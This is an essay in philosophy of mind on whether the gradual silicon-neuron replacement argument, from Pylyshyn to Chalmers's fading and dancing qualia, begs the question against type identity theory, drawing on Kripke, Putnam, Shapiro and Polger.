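# Does the silicon neuron argument beg the question? The identity theorist's dilemma about functionally identical chips

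## Identity theory, functionalism and what it means to beg the question

The silicon neuron argument is a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a conscious person's neurons, one at a time, with silicon chips that do the same work. Defenders hold that the person's experience would not fade, and they conclude that consciousness does not depend on what a brain is made of. Identity theorists, who take each kind of mental state to be a kind of physical state, answer with a dilemma. Either the chip can do everything the neuron can, in which case it belongs to the same physical type as the neuron, or it cannot, in which case it has not preserved the neuron's function.

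The dilemma rests on the complaint that anyone who starts with a chip that functions identically to a neuron but differs from it in kind has already assumed that the identity theory is false. Whether this complaint is fair depends on what identity theorists and their opponents hold, and on what counts as assuming a conclusion.

### Type identity theory

Gozzano and Hill, in *New Perspectives on Type Identity*, find versions of identity theory as far back as Lucretius and Hobbes, but trace its modern prominence to three articles of the 1950s, by U. T. Place, Herbert Feigl and J. J. C. Smart. Place (1956), in *Is consciousness a brain process?*, compared the claim that consciousness is a process in the brain with the claim that lightning is a motion of electric charges. Nobody learns what lightning is by reflecting on the word. Place thought the identification is justified because the moving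 charges explain why people report a flash, and he expected brain processes to explain in the same way what people report about their experience. It isn't enough that two things always occur together, since the tides vary with the moon, but a record of the tides is not a record of the moon. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Theory*, Feigl held that there is a single reality, which we represent in two conceptual systems.

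In *Sensations and brain processes*, Smart (1959) insisted that the "is" in "sensations are brain processes" is the "is" of strict identity, as in "7 is the smallest prime number greater than 5". If sensations only accompanied brain processes, they would be something extra. Smart rejected that view mainly on grounds of parsimony, because a dualist needs fundamental laws that tie configurations of billions of neurons to sensations, and he found such laws unlike anything else in science.

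The theory concerns types. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory* explains the difference between types and tokens with a telegram that reads "love and love and love", which contains five words (tokens) but only two different words (types). A token identity theorist holds that each particular pain is some particular brain event, and can allow that your pain and a Martian's are quite different kinds of event. A type identity theorist holds that pain in general is one kind of physical state, as water is H2O. The usual example of such a state is "C-fibre stimulation", a placeholder whose physiological accuracy doesn't affect the argument.

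Place and Smart both took the identity to be contingent, that is, true but possibly false. They had a reason. They assumed that anyone could know a necessary truth just by thinking, and people plainly cannot discover facts about their brains that way. Kripke (1980), in *Naming and Necessity*, broke the link between the two ideas: a truth can be necessary even though it took scientists to discover it. Identities, he argued, are all like this if they are true at all. The reasoning starts from a principle that Kripke writes in symbols, roughly

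∀x ∀y ((x = y ∧ Fx) → Fy),

which means that if x and y are one thing, whatever is true of x is true of y. Let F be the property of being necessarily identical with x. Everything is necessarily identical with itself, so x has F. Then if x is y, y has F too, and there is no possible situation in which x and y are two things.

Apparent exceptions involve descriptions. The first Postmaster General of the United States might not have been the inventor of bifocals, but only because "the inventor of bifocals" could have described someone other than Benjamin Franklin. Kripke called a term rigid if it refers to the same thing in every possible situation where it refers at all, and he argued that "pain" and "C-fibre stimulation" are both rigid. If pain is C-fibre stimulation, then, there could not be a pain that was not C-fibre stimulation, or C-fibre stimulation that was not a pain.

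A single exception refutes an identity claim, but not a generalization about what usually goes on in the brain when people are in pain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* gives the example that if having a mass of 1 kilogram is the same property as having a mass of 2.2 pounds, no possible object has one and lacks the other. In the same way, pain is not identical to a brain state if there is a possible system, even one that doesn't exist, that is in pain without being in that state. Kripke dwelt mostly on the opposite case, a brain state with no pain, but he noted that pain without the brain state is also a problem for the identity theorist. The silicon chips are supposed to provide a case of pain without the brain state.

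The word "relevant" matters because the theory identifies sensations with brain processes, not with the molecular activity inside them. Polger makes this point in *Are Sensations Still Brain Processes?*, which defends the theory in its modern form, with necessary identities. To be a counterexample, a creature must therefore differ from us in the physical kind that the theorist identifies with the sensation, not just in some physical detail of its brain.

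### Functionalism, and an amplifier

Functionalists hold that a mental state is the kind of state it is because of its causal role, whatever plays that role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) illustrates this with a deliberately simplified account of pain. On this account, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce anxiety, the belief that something is wrong with the body and the desire to be rid of the state. It also makes the creature wince or moan unless some stronger desire prevents it. C-fibre stimulation might play this role in humans, but if a silicon state played it in a Martian, the Martian would be in pain too.

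Some philosophers, including David Lewis and D. M. Armstrong, reach an identity theory through functionalism. They use pain's causal role only to find the physical state that plays it, and then say that pain is that state. Others, called role functionalists, say that pain is the higher-level property of having some state or other that plays the role. Type identity theorists oppose role functionalism, which is usually what "functionalism" means when used without qualification.

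A guitar amplifier illustrates the terms of the dispute. The *Mind/Brain Identity Theory* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a similar case. Older amplifiers contain glass valves, and many newer ones contain transistors. A valve has many causal powers, which are things it can do or undergo under given conditions. It can strengthen a weak signal, glow, heat the cabinet, and shatter when dropped. Its functional role consists only of the powers that matter to amplification, namely taking in a weak signal and putting out a stronger copy. The valve is the realizer of that role in the old amplifier, and the transistor is its realizer in the new one. The transistor does not glow, but the new amplifier still amplifies because glowing is not part of the role.

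But guitarists can hear the difference between valves and transistors, because the two distort the signal differently when the volume is turned up far enough. Whether they have the same role depends on the grain, meaning how finely one describes the parts, their states and their timing. The description "makes the signal stronger" fits both. An exact table of outputs for every input, including overloads, would distinguish them, and a fine enough table would distinguish two valves from the same factory. Smart, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, illustrates the general point with hedges clipped into the shape of peacocks. Two of them can have the same shape when seen from the path but different shapes when one looks closely at the twigs. A claim that two things have the same function is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the grain, and so is a claim that they are of the same physical type.

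### Putnam's argument from multiple realizability

In the late 1960s functionalism began to displace the identity theory, mainly because of an argument by Hilary Putnam. In *The nature of mental states*, first published in 1967, Putnam (1975) proposed that pain is a functional state of the whole organism. He described the organism's organization as a table that gives, for each internal state and set of sensory inputs, the probability of each next state and each motor output. The table does not specify what the internal states are made of.

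Putnam then argued that someone who identifies pain with a brain state would have to find a physical-chemical state that every creature in pain is in and that no creature incapable of pain could be in. It would have to be a possible state of a mammal's brain, a reptile's and an octopus's, and laws of nature would have to guarantee it in any extraterrestrial that can suffer. He did not think this impossible. Evolution produced nearly identical eyes in octopuses and mammals by separate routes, and it might have done the same with pain. But he thought the hypothesis very ambitious, and more so because the theory covers every psychological state. The theory has "collapsed", in his word, if a mammal and an octopus can both be hungry but hunger corresponds to different physical states in the two.

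In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives it, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Distinct physical kinds can realize one and the same mental kind, at least in some cases.
2. If distinct physical kinds can realize a mental kind, that mental kind is not identical to any one of them.
3. So some mental kinds are not identical to any one physical kind.

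The conclusion follows. An opponent has to reject a premise, and identity theorists have tried both.

Lewis challenged the inference from multiple realizability to non-identity. The claims that there is only one winning lottery number, that it is 03, and that it is 61 look inconsistent until one adds "per week" to the first, "this week" to the second and "last week" to the third. Likewise, pain may be one physical state in human beings and another in molluscs. This saves a kind of identity, and it would even let an identity theorist agree that someone with a silicon brain can be in pain. But it is a major concession, because the theorist no longer has a physical state that all creatures in pain share, and functionalists want to know what makes all of those states pain.

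The other reply is to deny that distinct physical kinds do realize the same mental kind. The word "realizability" often blurs two claims. A mental kind is multiply *realized* if distinct physical kinds actually realize it, and multiply *realizable* if they could. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives memory as an actual case, since it depends on the hippocampus in humans and on quite different structures, the mushroom bodies, in bees. Multiple realizability is the weaker claim, but given Kripke's point about necessity, it is enough to refute an identity. It is also harder to support, because nobody can examine a merely possible creature.

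Polger argues that the actual cases are less impressive than they look. Anyone who uses the octopus as an example must show both that it feels the same kind of pain as we do and that its brain state is of a different neurobiological kind. Its odd appearance shows neither. Reasoning from appearance, he remarks, would also imply that mammals, reptiles and molluscs could not all have hearts. Without good actual cases, he sees little reason to predict that the laws of nature permit such cases. Hill (2019), in *Mind, identity theory of*, considers type physicalism an open question, although according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the mainstream view is still that psychology does not reduce to neuroscience. The claim about the silicon brain concerns what is possible, so a verdict on octopuses or bees would not settle it.

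### Begging the question

An argument begs the question when it uses a premise that someone who doubts the conclusion has no independent reason to accept. Such an argument can still be valid. "Pain is not a brain state, therefore pain is not a brain state" is valid, since the premise cannot be true while the conclusion is false, but it is useless for persuading anyone who doubts the conclusion.

Polger argues that every major objection to the identity theory has the same valid form. If the theory is true, sensations and brain processes necessarily pair off one to one; there is some actual or possible variation in the pairing; so the theory is false. An objector who simply asserts that the variation is possible gives a modern identity theorist no reason to accept it, because such a theorist holds that sensations are necessarily brain processes and so denies the possibility. Tyndal makes a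 similar complaint about Kripke, that one must first find a disputed possible world plausible in order to accept that the identity of pain with C-fibre firings is not necessary.

An argument begs the question against a doubter if its premise has no support that the doubter can weigh without first giving up the doubt. The doubter's rejection of the premise is not enough. Anyone who rejects the conclusion of a valid argument must reject at least one premise to be consistent, so by that standard every valid argument would beg the question against everyone who doubted its conclusion. Kripke supports his premise by comparing pain with heat. It seems possible for heat not to have been molecular motion, he says, but we can explain this impression away, because we are imagining something else that produces the sensation of heat. He argues that this explanation fails for pain, because whatever feels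 like pain is pain. Polger replies that other explanations of the impression are available and that identity theorists may not owe one. He may be right, but he is answering an argument for the premise, so the charge of begging the question fits Kripke's full case less well than it fits the premise asserted alone.

Whether an argument begs the question also depends on whom it is addressed to. Place saw no contradiction in saying that a man has a pain while nothing is going on in his brain, and he took the identity of the two to be contingent. Using that possibility as a premise against him would therefore not beg the question, and the dispute would be over whether identities have to be necessary. Polger agrees that they do, so the same premise used against him assumes what he denies. Identity theorists can beg the question too. If they argue that robots feel nothing because feeling is a neural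 process and robots have no neurons, they give a functionalist no reason to agree.

Saying that a premise begs the question is different from saying that it is false. Putnam's claim that hunger has different physical correlates in mammals and octopuses may be false, but it does not beg the question, because biologists could investigate it without first settling the philosophy. Conversely, if pain without C-fibres is possible, an objector who merely asserts this against Polger has said something true but still begged the question. So an identity theorist who shows that the opponent's argument begs the question has shown only that the opponent needs to give a further reason, not that silicon brains would lack experience. The story of replacing neurons one by one is an attempt to give that reason, since it starts from a person whom both sides take to be conscious.

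## The gradual replacement argument, from Pylyshyn in 1980 to Chalmers in 1995

### Pylyshyn's chips and Cuda's homunculi

In 1980 the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn told an early version of the gradual replacement story to show where he thought the philosopher John Searle's views led. Searle had just argued that running a program is never enough for understanding. He imagined himself in a room, following written rules to match Chinese symbols to one another. People outside receive sensible answers in Chinese, though Searle understands no Chinese. He concluded that brains understand because of their causal powers, which a computer running the right program may lack.

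In his reply, *The "causal power" of machines*, Pylyshyn pointed out that on this view two systems could be functionally identical and still differ in their causal powers. He then supposed that chips gradually replace the cells in your brain, each programmed to have the same input-output function as the cell it replaces. If Searle is right, he said, you would probably keep talking as you do now, but at some point your talk would stop meaning anything to you, and you would only be making noises that other people took for words.

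Pylyshyn found this view astonishing, but he did not ask what you would be like with half the cells replaced, and his story concerns meaning rather than experience. He did respond to Searle's comparison with lactation. Searle saw nothing odd in the idea that only certain physical systems can think, since only certain physical systems can produce milk. Pylyshyn answered that physical and chemical properties define milk, whereas meaning is not a substance that the brain secretes. This reply would not persuade an identity theorist about pain, who thinks that pain is a physical kind just as milk is. Pylyshyn also asked Searle which level of the brain has to be made of the right stuff, whether neurons, protein molecules or atoms, and predicted that someone could simulate that level in the wrong stuff. But the lower the level, the more the replacement has to copy, and identity theorists will ask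 at what point it stops being a different kind of thing from the original.

Tom Cuda, in *Against neural chauvinism* (1985), imagined replacing the neurons with homunculi, little people who each do the work of one cell. He aimed to show, against Searle, that a mind does not need neurons. Homunculi are a harder test of this claim than chips, because each one resembles the man in Searle's room, busy with a small task and ignorant of what the whole system is thinking about. Anyone convinced by Searle's argument will be inclined to say that a head full of homunculi understands nothing. Cuda challenges that inclination by starting with an ordinary person and replacing one cell at a time, since the first replacement surely does not abolish the person's mind.

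Ten years later, Chalmers (1995) turned the story into an argument about experience in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. He described the scenario as relatively familiar and focused on what exactly stays the same when a chip replaces a neuron and what the half-replaced person would be like.

### What has to stay the same

Chalmers takes it for granted that experience depends in some lawful way on the physical properties of brains. He wants to know which properties. Some people have proposed the brain's biochemistry and others its quantum mechanics. Chalmers proposes its functional organization, which he defines as an abstract pattern of causal interaction among a system's parts. To specify one, you list

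1. a number of components,
2. for each component, a number of states it can be in, and
3. the dependency relations, which fix how each component's state depends on the previous states of all the components and on the inputs to the system, and how the system's outputs depend on the previous states of the components.

In symbols, if sᵢ(t) is the state of component i at time t, and x and y are the system's input and output, the dependency relations are functions fᵢ and g such that

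sᵢ(t+1) = fᵢ(s₁(t), …, sₙ(t), x(t)) and y(t+1) = g(s₁(t), …, sₙ(t)).

The specification includes nothing else about the components. For example, a system might have two components, A and B, each of which can be on or off. At every step, A takes B's previous state, and B takes the opposite of A's previous state. The system runs through four combinations and then repeats. Two lamps could realize this organization, and so could two canal gates that open and close. The description leaves out the heat of the lamps and the weight of the gates.

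Putnam's table listed states of the whole organism. Chalmers requires that a system have the right number of physical parts, that each part have the right number of states, and that the parts affect one another in the right way. A machine that produced a person's behaviour through quite different internal processes would not meet these requirements.

A brain, like an amplifier, has different functional organizations at different grains. Chalmers remarks that at a very coarse grain, a brain probably has just two components, its hemispheres. He chooses a grain fine enough to determine the system's behavioural capacities and dispositions, that is, what it does and what it would do in other circumstances. He thinks a neuron-by-neuron description is probably fine enough, and a coarser one might be. Two systems are functional isomorphs if they share their organization at this grain and are in corresponding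 states. He adds the condition about corresponding states because a sleeping twin might have the same organization as you but would not share your experiences.

According to Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance, any functional isomorph of a conscious system has experiences of exactly the same quality as the original's. The strength of this claim depends on the grain at which function is described. If the grain were fine enough to include every causal power of a neuron, only a near-duplicate of a brain would count as an isomorph, and few people would object to the principle. Chalmers chooses a coarser grain, at which a chip can differ from a neuron in many of its powers and still play the neuron's functional role. Critics have questioned this choice. Chalmers sets the grain by what matters to behaviour, but an identity theorist may suspect that experience depends on physical differences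 that never affect behaviour.

Many philosophers had described systems that seem to violate the principle. Ned Block imagined the population of China organized to reproduce the functional organization of a brain, and thought it bizarre that a group mind should result. Searle imagined a system of water pipes organized in the same way. These are cases of "absent qualia", because the systems are supposed to lack qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red or the ache of a headache. In cases of "inverted qualia", the isomorph does have experiences, but different ones, such as seeing blue where the original sees red. Chalmers replies that it seems just as strange that a hundred billion neurons should give rise to consciousness, and yet they do. He thought these competing intuitions led to a stand-off, and he meant the replacement story to break it.

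### The chip and the series

The argument begins by replacing one neuron with a silicon chip that "performs precisely the same local function as the neuron". Tiny transducers, which convert one kind of signal into another, turn incoming electrical signals and chemical ions into a digital signal. The chip computes on that signal, and further devices convert the result into the appropriate electrical and chemical outputs. The chip therefore exchanges the same currents and chemicals with its surroundings as the neuron did, although it works quite differently inside.

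In the second case a chip also replaces a neighbouring neuron. The two chips no longer need transducers between them, so Chalmers replaces these with a standard digital connection. Later cases have larger and larger groups of neighbouring chips, with biochemistry remaining only at the border between silicon and tissue. In the last case chips have replaced all the neurons, and no biochemical mechanism plays an essential part. Throughout, transducers and effectors link the system to a body, so it responds to its surroundings and moves as before.

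This description includes several stipulations, and later critics have attacked each of them. The first is that a chip can match a neuron's local function. Some doubt that silicon could do this. Chalmers replies that if it can't, silicon systems are not functional isomorphs and have no bearing on his principle.

A second stipulation is that the local function consists of inputs and outputs. As long as the chip gets these right, Chalmers says, the replacement doesn't change the system's functional organization. But a neuron affects its surroundings in many ways, and someone has to decide which effects count as outputs. Chalmers lists only electrical signals and chemicals. He leaves aside the glial cells, which surround and support the neurons, but adds that if they turn out to do something important, they are also components and chips will replace them.

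The digital connections raise a different problem. Neighbouring neurons affect each other through chemicals, but neighbouring chips do not, so by the second case the silicon has already lost a causal power that the tissue had. Chalmers considers the loss harmless because the state of each component still depends on the states of the others in the same way. Someone who holds that the chip must have all the neuron's causal powers will consider the loss a failure to preserve function, which is the second horn of the identity theorist's dilemma. The two sides can therefore agree on every physical detail of the chip and still disagree about whether it does what the neuron did.

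Chalmers also assumes that what holds for each part holds for the whole. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) retells the thought experiment with an explicit premise that each replacement preserves the behaviour of both the component and the whole system. In its version, a team of nanobots observes how a neuron signals, maps its connections, works out a digital equivalent, and then switches the neuron out and takes over its function. In a variant, the nanobots only pass messages to and from a software simulation elsewhere, which includes the synapses between replaced neurons as well as the neurons themselves. This variant moves even more of the brain's physical activity out of the head, and whether it preserves the same organization depends on one's view of the digital connections.

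### Why experience would not fade

Chalmers's argument is a *reductio ad absurdum*. He supposes that his opponent is right and derives a conclusion that he thinks nobody should believe. The steps are as follows.

1. Suppose that the laws of nature allow a functional isomorph of a conscious person that has no experience at all, because it consists of silicon. Call it Robot.
2. If they allow Robot, they also allow a series of systems leading from the person to Robot, in which each system differs only slightly from the one before and every system is a functional isomorph of the person.
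3. The person has vivid experiences and Robot has none, so somewhere in the series either vivid experience vanishes in a single step or experience fades through intermediate stages.
4. Vivid experience does not vanish in a single step.
5. If experience fades, some system in the middle of the series is conscious and rational but wrong about almost everything it is experiencing.
6. The laws of nature do not allow such a system.
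7. So they do not allow Robot either, and any functional isomorph of a conscious person is conscious.

Speaks (2018), in *Fading qualia and dancing qualia*, shortens this to two premises: if absent qualia are possible, so are fading qualia, and fading qualia are not possible. The first premise leaves most of the argument's assumptions unstated. It holds only if the series of isomorphs can exist and experience could not vanish suddenly.

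Chalmers gives several reasons for step 4. If replacing one neuron could extinguish a whole field of experience, the laws connecting brains with experience would contain a sudden jump unlike anything in the known laws of nature. Even in chaotic systems such as the weather, where small causes have large effects, the dependence is continuous, and intermediate causes have intermediate effects. The point at which the jump occurred, whether at 25 per cent replacement or at 50, would also be arbitrary. And if the critical neuron were itself replaced a few molecules at a time, changing a few molecules would switch experience off.

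He adds that one could make experience blink on and off by swapping that one neuron and its chip back and forth. This last consideration seems weaker than the others. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, points out that some researchers take seriously the hypothesis that ordinary experience comes in separate frames with gaps in between. Nobody would notice such gaps, because there is no experience during them.

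The remaining possibility is that experience fades gradually. Chalmers imagines the original person at a basketball game, among shouting fans, looking at the players' bright red and yellow uniforms and perhaps suffering from a throbbing headache. If experience fades, Joe, a system about halfway along the series, might see tepid pink where the original sees bright red, and many different shades might look the same to him. He might hear the crowd as a distant rumble and feel the headache as a faint twinge. But Joe is a functional isomorph of the original, so he exclaims about the vivid uniforms and may complain about the noise. If you ask him, he says he can see all sorts of subtly different reds.

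Joe isn't lying. On what Chalmers calls a functional construal of judgment, a person judges something if the right functional state is present, so Joe also judges that his experience is vivid. He cannot discover his mistake either. As Mogensen reconstructs the reasoning, noticing is a kind of cognitive processing that depends only on functional organization. The original person notices no mismatch between judgment and experience, because there is none, so Joe, who has the same functional organization, doesn't notice one either. Critics have pressed this point too, because an identity theorist who ties experience to a physical type may want to do the same for judging and noticing. In Searle's earlier version of the story, from 1992, the patient is instead horrified as his experience shrinks while his behaviour continues as before.

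Experience does fade when people fall asleep, for instance, but drowsy people also function less well, and they don't usually insist that they are wide awake and having intense experiences. Joe's experience would fade while nothing else changed. Chalmers says that in every familiar case, conscious beings who are neither distracted nor irrational can form roughly accurate judgments about their own experience. Joe, whom he considers fully rational, would be a huge exception, so Chalmers finds it much more reasonable to conclude that Joe's experience is as rich as the original's. If it has not faded halfway along the series, he sees no reason to think that it fades later, so he concludes that Robot is conscious too.

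People often present the argument in a simpler form that is easier to attack. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) presents it as an induction: replacing one neuron with a functionally identical chip is a negligible change, so the person's consciousness stays the same; repeat this until no neurons remain, and the silicon brain must be conscious. The same reasoning "proves" that a single grain of sand is a heap, since taking one grain from a heap always seems to leave a heap. Philosophers call such arguments sorites arguments, from the Greek word for a heap. The inductive version also assumes that a single replacement makes no difference to experience, which anyone who thinks that neurons matter has reason to doubt.

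Chalmers denies that his argument is a sorites, and he seems to be right. He never assumes that if one system in the series is conscious, the next must be. He allows that experience might dwindle gradually, and even that one last replacement might take a system from the faintest experience to none. (He may be conceding this only for the sake of argument, since Mogensen quotes him elsewhere as finding it odd that a single extra element could make a system conscious.) He objects to the middle of the series, where a conscious being would be badly wrong about its own experience. So the argument depends on a claim about how well conscious beings know their own experience, and it can fail if that claim is false or if the middle cases can be described in some other way.

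The argument does not depend on silicon. One could replace the neurons with Cuda's homunculi, connected by radio if they are too large to fit in the head. The result is more or less Block's population of China. Chalmers then has the homunculi take over one another's tasks, keeping written records of each component's state, until a single one does all the work, much as in Searle's Chinese room. He concludes that if the causal organization survives, even among marks on paper, the system has experiences, though the homunculus does not share them. Some readers will take this conclusion as a reason to look for a faulty premise. Chalmers accepts it, having already said that intuition is a poor guide in such cases.

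### Dancing qualia

The fading qualia argument leaves open whether Robot's experiences are like the original's, and Chalmers gives a second argument to show that they are. Suppose that you see red where your silicon isomorph sees blue, and consider the series of systems between you at intervals of ten per cent. Ten unnoticeable steps could not lead from red to blue, so at least two neighbouring systems must differ noticeably in their experience, although they differ in no more than a tenth of their make-up. Suppose you are one of them and Bill is the other. Surgeons install in your head a copy of the silicon circuit that Bill has where you have neurons, with a switch that puts either the neurons or the circuit in control. Each time they flip the switch, your experience of an apple changes from red to blue or back, so your qualia "dance". But your functional organization is the same in both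 positions, so you never remark on a change or, Chalmers argues, notice one, even when you are paying full attention. He finds this even harder to believe than Joe's situation, and in 1995 he considered dancing qualia the stronger argument, against absent as well as inverted qualia. Mogensen reports that Chalmers later came to regard the fading qualia argument as stronger.

### Natural possibility and plausibility

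Chalmers grants that Robot and Joe are conceivable. He says we can make sense of an isomorph without experience, just as we can of a universe in which Einstein's theory of relativity is false. Being able to conceive of such a universe is no evidence against the theory, which is about the laws of our own universe. Chalmers's claim is likewise about natural possibility, or what the actual laws of nature allow. He says they don't allow absent qualia, even if some other set of laws would.

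Chalmers therefore concludes only that the laws of nature guarantee the experience wherever the organization is present. This is weaker than role functionalism because it does not say what pain is. He calls the view nonreductive functionalism, and both dualists and some physicalists can accept it. A stronger conclusion would require showing that fading qualia are logically impossible. The argument starts from a conscious person, however, and it is an empirical fact that brains like ours are conscious. Analytic functionalism, roughly the view that mental words have functional definitions, could make that a necessary truth, but Chalmers observes that it would then be circular to use the argument to support that kind of functionalism.

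The weaker conclusion would still trouble an identity theorist. Given Kripke's point about necessity, one possible counterexample is enough to refute an identity claim, and whatever the laws of nature allow is possible. A silicon isomorph with a headache would be a counterexample, provided that it lacks the physical state that the theorist identifies with the headache.

Chalmers calls his reasoning a plausibility argument, not a proof, and compares it with Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment about a cat that quantum mechanics seems to leave neither alive nor dead. The cat doesn't refute any interpretation of quantum mechanics, but every interpretation has to account for it, and some accounts are easier to believe than others. Similarly, someone can still hold that silicon isomorphs lack experience, but they must then accept that a rational being could be massively wrong about its own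 experience, or that experience could vanish all at once. Carrying out the operation wouldn't settle the matter. Chalmers predicts that a person with the chips would report no change and become more convinced than ever that organization is what counts, but a critic who expects the person's experience to fade predicts the same report.

Chalmers's premise is that rational, attentive beings are broadly right about what they are experiencing, not that silicon can support experience. Many identity theorists would accept this premise about people with ordinary brains, but they may see no reason to extend it to someone whose brain is half silicon. If Chalmers extends it only because Joe's functional organization is normal, he begs the question by assuming something they dispute.

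The principle of organizational invariance is also conditional. Mogensen notes that it could be true even if only neurons, glia and similar cells could make up an isomorph of a human brain. To use it against the identity theory, one must also assume that an isomorph could be made of something else, and that it would then differ from the brain in physical kind in the respect that matters. Chalmers treats the difference between silicon and neurons as obvious, but the identity theorist's dilemma calls it into question.

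## Shapiro and Polger on same function and different kind, 2000 to 2011

### Corkscrews

In *Multiple Realizations* (2000), the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro asked when a physical difference between two things that do the same job makes them different realizers. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he thought that only differences in the properties relevant to the job count. Colour doesn't help to pull a cork, so a red corkscrew and a blue one are not different realizations. Shapiro said that a steel waiter's corkscrew and an aluminium one aren't either, because they do not differ in the properties that make them suitable for removing corks.

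If Shapiro is right, a difference in material is never enough by itself to make two things different in kind. On his view, the silicon chip that replaces a neuron in Chalmers's story might be the same kind of thing as the neuron, just as an aluminium corkscrew is the same kind of thing as a steel one, although it is natural to assume that chip and neuron differ in kind.

Some corkscrews do differ in relevant ways. Weiskopf (2020), in *The functional unity of special science kinds*, contrasts the waiter's corkscrew, which has a single lever that rests on the rim of the bottle, with the winged corkscrew, which has two arms that lift the screw when you push them down. Shapiro poses a dilemma for anyone who says that these are two realizations of one kind. If the two don't differ in the causal properties that enable them to do their job, there is only one realization. If they do, they are different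 kinds, and "if they are different kinds then they are not the same kind".

That last remark doesn't rule out much, though it sounds like a truism. A poodle and a terrier are different kinds of dog, but both are still dogs. Shapiro needs a further reason to deny that the two corkscrews share a kind that matters to science, and his reason concerns laws. Scientists group things together because they expect to find out something general about them, but Shapiro argues that things that do the same job in really different ways have little in common apart from the job. Anyone who knows what the words mean already knows that all mousetraps can be used to catch mice, or that camera eyes like ours and the compound eyes of insects both enable animals to see. Shapiro calls such generalizations "numbingly dull".

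Jaegwon Kim had argued for a similar conclusion in 1992. In his view, causal powers determine scientific kinds, and an instance of a mental state has exactly the powers of the physical state that realizes it, so mental states whose realizers have different powers belong to different kinds. In *Multiple Realization and Methodology in the Neurological and Psychological Sciences*, Aizawa and Gillett quote a later passage in which Kim defends the other half of the dilemma. He sees no clear reason to count two realizers as distinct unless they differ significantly in what they cause and in the laws that govern them.

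Shapiro asked why anyone who doesn't know how the brain produces a mind should be confident that there are many truly distinct ways to build one. Rosenberg (2001), in *On Multiple Realization and the Special Sciences*, answered that natural selection makes such variety likely. Selection favours variants for their effects, so it doesn't favour either of two structures with the same effects, and in the long run different structures end up doing the same job. Most genes consist of DNA, but retroviruses use RNA, and prions, proteins that pass on their shape to other proteins, use neither. Rosenberg expected the realizers of mental states to be even more varied, since cognition is more complex than digestion or protein synthesis.

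He also pointed out that selection can produce at most similar functions, not identical ones. This helps Shapiro, who can reply that structures that do only roughly the same job may not share a function at any level of detail that matters. It also makes evolution a poor guide to the silicon neuron, because the engineers in the replacement story build each chip to match its neuron exactly.

Weiskopf objects to Shapiro more directly, using the example of lateral inhibition. In many eyes, a strongly stimulated cell dampens its neighbours' signals, which sharpens the edges in an image. The horseshoe crab does this with a nearly random tangle of fibres that use histamine as their transmitter. Mammals do it in a layered retina with different types of cell and a different transmitter, GABA. A surgeon couldn't expect the crab's mechanism to work in a mammal's eye. Yet both animals perceive Mach bands,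 illusory light and dark stripes at the ends of a brightness gradient, and the standard explanation is that both have lateral inhibition. Nobody could have learned this from the definition of an eye, so it isn't dull in Shapiro's sense.

Engineers have also built silicon retinas that include lateral inhibition. Their electrical responses resemble those of biological retinas, but they contain no neurotransmitters, so compounds that block transmitter release have no effect on them. Weiskopf concedes that the standard explanation of Mach bands may be wrong, but even then the different eyes would have lateral inhibition in common. Shapiro infers that things with different causal properties do not share a kind, and these examples seem to show that the inference is not valid in general.

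They show less about experience. A silicon retina carries out an early step in processing an image, but it doesn't follow that a silicon brain would see anything. If a silicon brain could have a headache, it would have something very interesting in common with people, and Shapiro's complaint about dull laws would not apply. But the two sides disagree about whether it could have a headache, so neither can assume an answer.

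### Polger's four kinds of variation

Shapiro's dilemma is about functional kinds in general, while Polger was defending the identity theory of sensations. According to the summary on his web page *Manuscripts and Conference Papers*, *Putnam's Intuition* (2002) distinguishes four interpretations of the claim that mental states are multiply realizable. Polger considered some common formulations of the claim almost certainly true and others not at all plausible, and he argued that the plausible ones do no harm to the identity theory. He thought the standard formulation was much stronger than the intuition behind it supports. It is easy to agree that a creature could be in pain without being physically just like a human being, but it is a much larger step to say that anything at all could be in pain if it had the right organization.

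A version of the article became a chapter of Polger's book *Natural Minds* (2004). In a review of the book, Pilotti observes that Polger doesn't commit himself to any particular level at which mind and brain are identical. This is prudent, since nobody yet knows how biochemical processes give rise to sensations. But until someone says which physical state a headache is, nobody can say whether a silicon chip could be part of one.

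In *The Mind Incarnate*, Shapiro (2004) concluded that multiple realizability is much less obvious than philosophers had assumed. Weiskopf reports that Shapiro argued in the book that anything with a humanlike mind would need sensory receptors spread over a surface in varying densities, maps of that surface in the brain, and a broadly modular organization. Weiskopf replies that many of these constraints concern organization rather than material. If so, a silicon brain could meet them just as well as a biological one, and if surgeons replaced a brain's neurons one by one with silicon chips, the resulting brain would presumably meet them automatically.

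Polger returned to the subject in *Are Sensations Still Brain Processes?*, which came out in 2011. There he sorted the objections to the identity theory by the kind of variation they appeal to in the pairing of sensations with brain processes:

- **Actual variation:** there are real cases in which sensations and brain processes do not pair off one to one. Putnam's octopus is supposed to be an example.
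- **Nomological variation:** the laws of nature allow such cases, whether or not there are any. Polger finds this claim in the work of Jerry Fodor, Putnam's former student.
- **Metaphysical variation:** such cases are possible in the broader sense that Kripke had in mind when he argued that identities are necessary.
- **Logical variation:** such cases are at least logically possible, so that no amount of physical information would enable someone to work out the pairing by reasoning alone. Chalmers and Frank Jackson argue from this kind, and The Brains Blog's *Identifying the Identity Theory* connects it with Chalmers's zombies, imaginary creatures that are physically like us but have no experience.

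Whatever is actual is also possible in the other three senses, so a critic with an actual case would need nothing else. The weaker claims are easier to defend but may be less effective as objections. Polger, for example, grants logical variation because he thinks people have to discover by investigation which brain processes are sensations. He denies that this makes sensations and brain processes two different things. That conclusion also requires the premise that any true identity could in principle be worked out by reasoning from the physical facts, and he finds no good argument for that premise.

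The gradual replacement story belongs with nomological variation, since Chalmers's claim is about what the laws of nature allow. Polger discusses this kind of variation mainly in connection with Fodor, who argued that the special sciences, such as psychology and economics, often find interesting generalizations about events that have nothing in common physically. Fodor's example was money, which can be coins, banknotes or sea shells. Polger doubts that we can learn much about sensations from an analogy with economics.

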